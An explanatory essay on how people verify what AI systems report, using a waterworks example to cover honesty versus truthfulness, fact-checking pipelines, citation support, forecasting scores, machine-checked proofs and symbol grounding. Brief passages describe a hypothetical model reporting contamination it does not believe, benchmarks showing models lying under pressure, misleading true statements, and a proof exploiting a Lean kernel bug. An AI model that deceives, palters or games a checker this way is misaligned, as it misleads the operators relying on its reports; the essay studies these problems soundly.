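# Verifying what AI systems report: grounding and intersubjective agreement

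## What does it mean to verify what an AI says?

People act on many statements from AI systems that they cannot confirm, from readings of medical scans to explanations of why a machine failed. Verifying such a statement means finding out whether it deserves belief without just taking the system's word for it. We can compare the statement with the thing it is about or with the judgments of other observers, human or artificial.

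Suppose a waterworks connects an AI system to sensors that log the chlorine level and cloudiness of the water in a storage tank. Overnight the chlorine falls and the cloudiness rises, and in the morning the system reports that bacteria have contaminated the water. The operator can send a sample to a laboratory, which cultures it and counts the bacteria. She can also show the log to a few chemists and ask how they interpret it, or give the same log to other AI models.

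Only the laboratory's procedure tests the water itself. If the tank holds no bacteria, none will grow, whatever anyone expected, unless the flask was dirty. An *external check* is a test like this, whose result depends on the thing the claim is about and not only on what observers think of it. The chemists and the other models can supply *intersubjective agreement*, which is the same verdict from several observers. Whether a check is external depends on the procedure, not on who carries it out. A chemist who takes her own sample from the tank performs an external check. A chemist who reads the log adds her expertise, but her verdict depends on the water only through the sensors that the system has already read.

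Researchers call the correct answer *ground truth* when they know it independently of the report and can score the report against it. Until the laboratory calls back, the operator has no ground truth, and the bacteria are a *latent variable* for her, something the person asking cannot observe directly. Whether a fact is latent depends on the observer and her tools. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree.

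### How a language model learns to make statements

The system at the waterworks is a *language model*, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further on human or automated feedback. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had more than a hundred billion of them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the prediction stage works. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers. The model then estimates a probability for every token that might come next, based on the tokens so far. Training adjusts the parameters to make the token that did come next in the document more probable in that context.

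As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called an *activation*. Activations matter for verification because they may contain information that does not appear in the answer.

A model trained only to predict text continues documents. Developers then train it further to answer questions, a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvements to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Much of post-training relies on *human feedback*, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Developers often have other models do some of the rating.

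Neither stage rewards truth directly. Prediction rewards the token an author wrote, whether the author was right or wrong, and feedback rewards the answer a rater prefers. When authors are well informed and raters are careful, this may be nearly the same as rewarding truth. But feedback cannot depend directly on facts hidden from the people giving it, as Friedl and colleagues stress. A rater who cannot see the bacteria can only reward an answer that looks right to her.

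### Reference, truth and honesty

Someone deciding whether to believe the report about the tank may be asking whether its words refer to anything, whether it is true, or whether the system is being honest. People often confuse these questions, but a test that settles one may not settle the others.

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt a contrast from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, ants wander through the sand and happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend who is taking a logic class texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing about anyone, but the friend has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved it.

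A model's fluent sentence might resemble either, but Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards the text message. They draw on externalism, the view that a word can get its referent from the history of its use in a community, whatever the individual speaker knows. English speakers referred to H₂O as "water" before anyone knew its chemistry. On an imagined Twin Earth, where a different but similar-looking liquid fills the lakes, people with the same beliefs would use "water" to refer to that liquid. A model that learned the word from human text may inherit its history, though Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the way this requires. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They argue that models lack direct access to the world and rely on content that humans have already connected to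 it.

The operator can test the output without settling the dispute. She can read it as an English sentence and check that sentence against the tank, even if the word "water" in the output refers to nothing. She would then be verifying her own interpretation of the output. The outcome of the dispute does determine whether the system has made a claim at all, and therefore whether there is anything for it to be honest or dishonest about.

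Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it matches the facts and *honest* if it gives what the answering system finds most probable. They illustrate how an answer can be honest but untruthful with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report a player offside, the referee repeats their mistake. A second referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct report and disallows a good goal. He is also honest but wrong. These two kinds of mistake need different remedies. A model that relies on a faulty chlorine sensor needs a better sensor, while one that misinterprets accurate readings needs better training.

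For a true statement by a speaker who believes otherwise, a standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes that the man is with his cousins. The man is in fact in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition of lying Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true. (The entry calls his statement "untruthful", because it uses "truthful" to mean sincere. In Friedl and colleagues' usage the statement was truthful and dishonest.)

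The model could be in Ibbieta's position. It might judge that the water is most likely clean but report contamination because its instructions push it to justify closing the tank for overdue maintenance. If a cracked pipe happens to have let bacteria in, the laboratory will confirm the report, and the operator will trust the model more when she should trust it less.

Checking whether a model is honest requires a practical definition of what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They also put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, and measure honesty by comparing what it says there with its belief. Accuracy is how well the belief matches ground truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training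 compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are old now, but the result shows that a good score for factual accuracy is not evidence of honesty. The test would miss a model that told the same lies under neutral questioning, and would count it as honest but misinformed.

A true and sincere statement can still deceive. If the model mentions only that last week's sample passed inspection and leaves out the overnight readings, the operator may drink the water. Philosophers call this paltering. The scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, cover true statements that a model deliberately frames to leave a false impression. They exclude miscalculations, unless separate evidence points to an attempt to mislead, and falsehoods that the model produces on request and labels as false.

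### The case for testing and the case for asking

The simplest argument for external checks is that they can contradict what everyone believes. Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, gives the example of counting human chromosomes. In 1921 Painter concluded that there were 48, and he kept to that number even though he noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. Over the next 33 years at least 40 studies confirmed 48. In 1956 Tjio and Levan treated cultured cells so that the chromosomes spread out in one plane, and counted 46. Ford and Hamerton found the same number straight away in the cells that give rise to sperm and eggs.

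The 40 studies show that researchers can look for themselves and still agree on a wrong answer. The chromosomes they looked at were crowded and hard to count, and they presumably knew which number to expect. Better technique was not enough to correct the error. Three researchers independently discovered the treatment that disperses the chromosomes in 1952, and all three still got the count wrong. An observer's contact with the thing has to be good enough to reveal when an expectation is wrong.

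Agreement can also determine what people measure. In the 1840s, leading public health experts in London held that cholera spread through foul air. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, the statistics on cholera deaths covered the factors that mattered under this theory, such as the elevation of the land, since bad air supposedly stayed low. John Snow published his case for water in 1849, but the statistics did not include the victims' water source until William Farr added it in 1853. Even after the outbreak of 1854, the Board of Health saw "no reason to adopt this belief", according to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. The tank has the same weakness. If the contaminant is lead but the sensors record only chlorine and cloudiness, every chemist and model that reads the log may agree that the water is fine.

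The argument for relying on agreement starts from the fact that people can test very little themselves. The operator doesn't watch the colonies grow in the laboratory but trusts the report she is sent, so even an external check reaches most people as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* counts history, science and politics among the things we know largely from others, and notes that most of us lack the time and resources to confirm such matters ourselves. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's view that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony. For many questions, the only check people can make is whether other sources agree.

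Arithmetic supports this too, if the observers err independently. Suppose contamination and clean water were equally likely beforehand, and each of three chemists judges such logs correctly nine times in ten, whether the water is contaminated or clean. If all three report contamination, the odds that they are right are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the odds are 9 to 1. Errors that observers tend to make together, called *correlated errors*, can make a unanimous verdict weaker evidence, and nobody can detect this from the verdict alone.

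Philosophers disagree about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. Reductionists, in a tradition going back to Hume, require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, allow a listener to believe what people say unless there is some reason for doubt. Reid argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. His presumption is hard to justify for a language model, whose dispositions come from its training. The reductionist demand looks more reasonable here, and agreement alone cannot meet it. If Bill vouches for Alice and Carly vouches for Bill, the chain of vouching either leads back to Alice or never ends. Eventually someone has to compare past reports with the facts. The operator could do this by sampling the tank on random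 days and recording how often the model was right.

### Two meanings of "grounding"

Writers on these questions use the word "grounding" for two quite different things. In Google Cloud's *Grounding API*, a guide for software developers, grounding is the ability to connect a model's output to verifiable sources of information. A plainer name for this relation between a claim and a document that backs it is *source support*. Philosophers more often have in mind *referential grounding*, which is whatever makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing in the world. (Coelho Mollo and Millière find five notions of grounding in the literature and complain that people conflate them.)

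A claim can be false even when its source supports it. A model may accurately quote an inspection certificate that says the water is clean, even though the inspector signed it the day before the pipe cracked. Floridi and colleagues define an output as hallucinated when it goes beyond what a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable content. By this definition, an output can be false without being hallucinated if the content was wrong, and a hallucinated output can be true by luck. A citation also does not settle whether the model's words refer to things in the world. It links the model's text to more text, so it will not persuade a sceptic who doubts that the word "water" in the model's answer refers to water.

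### Reports about the system itself

The report about the tank is a claim about the world. The operator might also ask the model how sure it is or what persuaded it, and the model might answer that it relied on the drop in chlorine. That answer is a *self-report*, a statement about the model's own states, knowledge, reasoning or behaviour. Sampling the water can't show whether it is true, because its truth depends on the model's processing. The relevant facts about that processing may be hidden even from the system's developers, who usually have no direct access to what an AI system believes, as Friedl and colleagues point out.

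The fluency of a self-report is poor evidence that it is accurate. Models learn from text in which people explain their reasons and describe their states of mind. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training. A model could therefore give a convincing account of its reasoning even if nothing in its processing matched it. Other models are not much help in checking the account, since they have learned from similar text and normally see only the first model's words.

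The operator can still check the self-report externally by making a copy of the log, restoring the chlorine readings to normal and running the model again. If the model still reports contamination, the drop in chlorine was not necessary for the verdict. This is evidence against the self-report but doesn't refute it, because the model may have relied on the chlorine the first time and fallen back on the cloudiness the second. To find out which happened, researchers would have to examine the model's activations, or change them and see whether the answer changes.

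## How are an AI's factual claims checked against evidence?

A long answer from a language model usually mixes true and false claims, so most checking methods first split it into smaller parts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *FActScore*. They had three AI systems write short biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces it did not. A single verdict on each sentence would have hidden this, so they broke each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

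SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed a year later and pairs a language model with Google Search instead of relying on Wikipedia. Newer systems have replaced the ones that Min and colleagues tested, but researchers still use the procedure, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) calls "decompose-then-verify".

### From an answer to a score

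Suppose the waterworks operator asks an assistant about one of her tanks and gets this answer: "Morgan & Sons built the Hill Road tank in 1962, a year after the Eastfield tank. It got a new lining in 2019." A checking program first has a language model split the answer into separate claims, such as "Morgan & Sons built the Hill Road tank" and "It got a new lining in 2019".

Splitting plain prose into claims mostly works. In *VetScore* (2026), a checker for answers to veterinary questions, researchers read 120 splits and found problems in 11. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a claim partly unsplit, two contained a word like "it" with nothing to refer to, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by only 0.07 on average.

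Splitting does more damage when the meaning lies in the connection between the parts. If the assistant writes that the old lining failed because the contractor used the wrong resin, a program may find evidence that the lining failed and that the resin was wrong, but none that the resin caused the failure. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses this by returning to the full claim after the split. A passage counts as evidence only if it appears word for word in the source and entails the whole claim. Splitting also doesn't always improve verification. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), it helped a great deal when each sub-claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. When there was evidence only for the claim as a whole, or the verdicts on the parts were unreliable, splitting helped less and sometimes made the results worse.

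The program then rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. For example, "It got a new lining in 2019" must be rewritten to name the tank. Skipping this step lets errors through. *Grounding*, a Stanford lecture by Datta, Mitchell and Taly (2023), gives the example of a chatbot's answer about a telephone company. The answer gave a customer service number and added that "this number" was available around the clock. Both sentences appeared in the company's documents, but the second was about a different number. Rewriting can also change a claim's meaning. In *TriQua* (2026), a comparison of splitting methods, VeriScore produced the most self-contained claims, but they followed from the original text less often. The program may replace "it" with "the Eastfield tank" when the assistant's answer was about another tank, and then check a claim that the assistant never made.

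Next the program looks for evidence. It can reuse the passages that the assistant retrieved while answering, or run a new search for each claim. Datta and colleagues warn that new searches are prone to confirmation bias, because a query built from a claim tends to return pages that resemble it. Finding nothing is also hard to interpret. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotators had inferred an error because Wikipedia did not mention the information. For instance, an actor's page did not mention the donations to charity that Perplexity credited him with. Three were the annotators' mistakes, including one where the missing fact was on Wikipedia's page about a newspaper rather than the page about the man who had worked there.

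To judge support, the program uses a language model to check whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. "The turtle moved" entails "one animal moved" and contradicts "no animal moved". These models can miss a relevant line in a long passage, and they can reject a correct claim when the evidence for it is split between two documents.

The last step combines the verdicts, and the choice of formula can make an unsupported claim look supported. Datta and colleagues describe a common formula. If each of several passages gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it supports a claim, the claim's score is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ). One strong passage is enough to give the claim a high score, as it should be. But ten irrelevant passages that each score 0.1 by chance give the claim a score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, because the formula treats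 them as independent pieces of evidence.

*FActScore* gives every atomic fact in an answer the same weight, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong birthday. *VetScore* weights claims by risk for this reason. *FActScore* also measures only precision, the share of stated facts that have support, so a model can get a perfect score by stating one supported fact. The paper that introduced SAFE therefore adds a measure of recall, which is the number of supported facts divided by K, the number a reader would want, and capped at 1. Its score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An answer with 32 supported facts and no errors has a precision of 1, but when K is 64 its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.67. Among the older models in *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5%, compared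 with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

### How well citations hold up

AI assistants now attach citations to many of their answers, so readers can start by checking those. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

Invented sources are now a fairly small part of the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by the systems it tested were hallucinated. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 1–2%.

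AI assistants' citations often don't support the claims they follow. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from their use of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran current models on 1,000 of the prompts. They split the answers into claims and compared them with the pages the assistants had retrieved. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. Many of the remaining claims had support elsewhere, so they weren't necessarily false or invented. Some were supported by another citation in the same answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% were supported by a page that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. The researchers found no support in any retrieved page for at least 15–20% of claims. These were also the least accurate, with an average factuality rating of 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for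 claims that the adjacent citation supported in ChatGPT's answers. A language model gave the ratings and came within a point of human raters only 67–77% of the time, so small differences between ratings mean little.

Assistants that write long research reports do no better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases. Support fell as the models searched more. GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% as its tool uses rose from 2 to 150, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many pages to keep track of.

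Their strict scoring may explain part of the gap. They count uncertain cases as failures, and they apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant to cover only some of them. Still, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2026) found a similar range of 40–80% with a different method.

In the European Broadcasting Union's study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of four AI assistants gave to questions about the news in spring 2025. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers and with accuracy in 20%. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but do not support the claim. In one case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute,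 but reported that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

The journalists also caught a fault that checking each claim separately would miss. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. These pages left out the two constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. A program could find support for every sentence in such an answer and give it a perfect score.

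### When the source is wrong

Onweller and colleagues call their measure of support "factual accuracy", but a claim can have perfect support and still be false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A website that tracks these problems listed them as open, so a checker comparing the claim with the website would have passed it. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, then explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution himself. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. (OpenAI's models have solved open problems since. In May 2026 one of them settled a question about distances between points in the plane that Erdős had asked in 1946, as noze, a company blog, recounts in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.)

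Bloom's list recorded what one well-informed person knew. Most documents are likewise testimony, so comparing a claim with them tests it against the world only to the extent that their authors examined the facts themselves. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that credited a film producer with several awards for his first film as a director. A table in the same article correctly listed one award, and the news article cited for the others did not mention them. The EBU traced a claim by Gemini about Musk to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde* that readers without a subscription could not read.

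Checking a claim against a document counts as an external check only when the claim is about the document. Reading the inspector's certificate shows what the inspector reported about the tank, but not whether the tank is clean. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They define their score relative to a source that the user trusts and do not claim that it measures truth itself.

The verdict can therefore depend on which documents the program finds. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE, the new counts of supported claims correlated closely with the old ones (0.93), but the counts of unsupported claims less so (0.82). Assistants differ more widely in what they read. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but neither site appeared in Claude's. *Assessing Web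 Search* (Vykopal et al., 2026) scores the credibility of an assistant's sources separately from whether they support its answers. This seems the right practice, because better sources would help an assistant that accurately repeats bad ones, but not one that misreports good sources and needs to read them more carefully.

Checking an AI's claim against a document is still worthwhile, because we often know more about how reliable the document's author is than about how reliable a particular answer from a language model is. For example, a waterworks that has compared its inspector's certificates with laboratory results for years has good reason to accept the next certificate.

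### What a flag is worth

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and a checker flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It would flag 80 false claims and 45 true ones, so 36% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 45 | 855 | 900 |
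| All claims | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 125 claims, of which 80 (64%) are actually false. It misses another 20 false claims, so 2.3% of the claims that pass are false, compared with 10% before checking. The checker will probably miss a false claim if the claim's source contains the same mistake.

The flags become less useful as the assistant becomes more accurate. If 990 of the 1,000 claims are true, the same checker raises about 58 flags, and only 8 of them are right. Someone investigating them will find nothing wrong six times out of seven, and may well stop checking the flags.

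A checker can be poor at picking out false claims and still give a good estimate of how many there are. In the table, it passes 87.5% of claims when 90% are true. Its estimate is off by only 2.5 points, although it misjudged 65 claims, because the false claims it passed partly offset the true claims it flagged. The automated version of *FActScore* came within 2% of the human score, which is good evidence that it can rank models but little evidence that any single flag is correct. Researchers who know the checker's two error rates can correct the estimate. They subtract the 5% false-alarm rate from the 12.5% of claims it flagged, divide by the difference between the 80% of false claims it catches and the 5% false-alarm rate, and recover the true figure of 10%. This works only if the rates hold for the new material, and a checker tested on biographies may behave quite differently on medical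 advice.

### Checks that do not go through testimony

Some claims can be checked without relying on what anyone has written. The simplest case is a claim about a computation. In an example from Datta and colleagues, someone asks a model why 11 + 12 = 25, and the model provides an explanation. One line of code would show that the sum is 23. Running a program can also check a claim that it works, but only for the inputs tried. A function for averaging a list of numbers may pass a hundred tests and then crash on an empty list. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, one misunderstanding of the task can make both wrong.

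People can check claims about physical things by repeating the measurement. If the errors in a chlorine reading are random and independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so averaging 100 readings cuts it to a tenth. But averaging doesn't correct a sensor that always reads 0.2 milligrams per litre too low. To detect that error, the operator needs a different instrument or a sample with a known chlorine content. Repetition also failed to correct the biologists who kept counting 48 human chromosomes instead of 46.

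A claim about the future can be checked once the outcome is known. The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a pipe will burst this winter. It scores 0.04 if the pipe bursts and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

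The error is squared to discourage exaggeration and hedging. If the event has probability q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. Any other p worsens the expected score, so training on this score rewards a model for reporting its best estimate of the probability. Other scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, share this property.

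Another advantage of testing AI systems with forecasts is that no document contains the answer when the model makes the prediction, so neither the model nor the person rating it can copy it. But a single result proves little. If the pipe holds, the 80% forecast may still have been right, and it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Somebody also has to establish what happened, which for distant events usually means relying on a news report.

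### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a program can check an argument completely. In the language Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to verify each step. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, together with a Lean proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about it two days later in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on *Computational Complexity*, his blog with Gasarch.

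The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number δ above zero such that no algorithm can solve every formula within 2^(δn) steps. *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (Enter.co) reports that on 16 October OpenAI's model found an algorithm that, for every δ above zero, takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough, and that the model checked the proof in Lean the next day.

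The Lean kernel's check does not depend on OpenAI's reputation or on whether any mathematician has followed the argument. However, it cannot establish whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. According to the Root.cz article *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the published paper. This bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean check does not cover the paper's stronger bound.

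A small error in the statement could have made the proof worthless. To refute the hypothesis, one must show that for *every* δ above zero, some algorithm needs at most about 2^(δn) steps. If the statement had used "some δ below 1" instead, the proof would only have established a theorem computer scientists have known since the 1980s, and the kernel would still have accepted it. The formal model must also define a "step" correctly, because if one step could do unlimited work, any problem would look easy. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean. Reading the statements is at least manageable. For one release of ten mathematical results, noze counted twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages of proof.

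The kernel is software too, and it has had bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a flaw in the kernel, according to the developers' account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that a separately written checker, nanoda, did not share the flaw, but that Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit a different bug in each program. Proofs written in good faith almost never trigger such bugs, but a system that searches hard for anything the kernel will accept might, so it makes sense to run more than one checker on proofs written by AI.

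### Claims that no such check can reach

Min and colleagues chose biographies because their score assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether a source supports a claim. That assumption fails for many of the questions people ask AI systems, and many other questions concern facts that no test can check.

Some claims cannot be checked because the event left no trace. For example, the assistant might tell the operator that the foreman telephoned a warning about the concrete in 1962, when nobody wrote the call down and everyone involved has since died. Claims about what would have happened are also difficult to check. An engineer can test whether a certain resin usually shortens the life of a lining, but she cannot rerun the history of this tank with a different resin. Some forecasts cannot be scored because they reach a century ahead or depend on a condition that is never met.

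On some questions, people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about the answer. When the EBU asked the four assistants "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", the journalists found significant problems, apart from sourcing, in 40% of the answers, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Each of an assistant's claims about Hungarian elections, courts and newspapers can be checked using the steps above. But further measurement can't settle whether the facts make Orbán a dictator, because that depends on what the word means and how much weight each fact deserves.

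## Can a model refer to things it has never perceived?

When we check whether the Hill Road tank got a new lining in 2019, we assume that "the Hill Road tank" refers to a particular tank. Nobody doubts this when the writer is an engineer who has climbed the tank. But a language model trained only on text has never seen a tank, and some philosophers think its words aren't about anything until we read them.

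### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the *symbol grounding problem*. He imagined someone who speaks no language trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters she looks up leads to more characters, which Harnad compared to a merry-go-round. She might eventually memorise which strings define which, but she would never find out that one of them means "horse".

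Harnad was criticizing the AI of the time, in which programs followed explicit rules for handling symbols. One of the best known was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It carried out typed commands to move virtual blocks around, but the word "block" matched those objects only because Winograd had programmed it to. Harnad argued that the symbols in such a program mean something only to the people who interpret them.

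Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Unlike a symbol in SHRDLU, then, the vector for "tank" is not an arbitrary label. But the model still derives it from text and uses it to produce more text, so Harnad's worry still applies. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this new version the *vector grounding problem*.

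*Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, illustrates this question with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The other islander doesn't notice as long as they exchange pleasantries. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

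A current model could give plenty of advice about bears because so many people have written about them, so the story is a poor guide to what such systems can do. But Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't depend on the octopus failing to reply convincingly. They take meaning to be a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has only ever had the form, so on their view it can't have learned meaning, however well it replies.

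### The argument from form

Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. A model trained on text has access only to form, meaning the marks and the patterns they make.
2. Form does not determine what words refer to.
3. A system's words have a meaning of their own only if something other than its readers' interpretation determines what they refer to, and the system has access to it.
4. So a model's outputs mean something only to us.

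Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a case that supports the second premise. Suppose some people produce the same text as English speakers but mean wildly different things by it. A model trained on their writing would presumably have the same parameters as one trained on English speakers' writing, and give the same answers. It is not obvious that such people could exist. What we write depends on what happens to us, and a community that used "bear" for coconuts would be unlikely to write that bears attack people. But subtler differences in meaning could leave the text unchanged. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and on Putnam's Twin Earth might have written the same sentences about "water" while referring to different liquids.

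Twin Earth also shows where the argument might fail. There, the reference of "water" depended on the liquid people had been dealing with, not on their beliefs about it. If text gives a model the right kind of connection to the things people write about, the model has access to more than form, and the first premise is false. Most of the dispute is about whether text can provide that connection.

### Five things called grounding

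Part of the difficulty lies in the word "grounding" itself. These are the five notions that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both pick out the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" goes with the feel of kicking and the sight of a pitch |
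| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" goes with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they are saying | A listener asks the speaker to repeat a garbled sentence |
| Epistemic | Language and stored information | MYCIN, an early medical program, looked up symptoms in a database of rules about blood infections |

Engineers often use "grounding" to mean support from sources, which is a kind of epistemic grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

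Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to sensorimotor representations, some of which preserve the shapes objects project onto the senses, while others pick out the features we use to tell categories apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only joins one representation to another. Suppose engineers link a model's vector for "tank" to a vector the model computes from photographs of tanks. The second vector is also a list of numbers inside the system, so we can still ask what makes it about tanks. If it is about tanks because it resembles them, then the resemblance connects the system to the world, rather than the link between word and image.

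The remaining kinds have the same problem. MYCIN's rules were more symbols, and two speakers can settle on a shared meaning only if they have representations that are already about something. A few logical words may be exceptions. The meaning of "and" might be just the inferences it allows, such as inferring "it rained" from "it rained and the tank overflowed".

This argument rules out links between vectors, but a camera is also physically connected to the tank, since light from the tank causes the image. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) reports that the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper counts such direct contact as a second form of sensorimotor grounding. They argue that contact isn't necessary, because most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. They also argue that it isn't sufficient, because being caused by something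 isn't enough to represent it. Whether perception makes a model's representations *better* is a separate question that researchers can investigate by experiment.

### The case that text is enough

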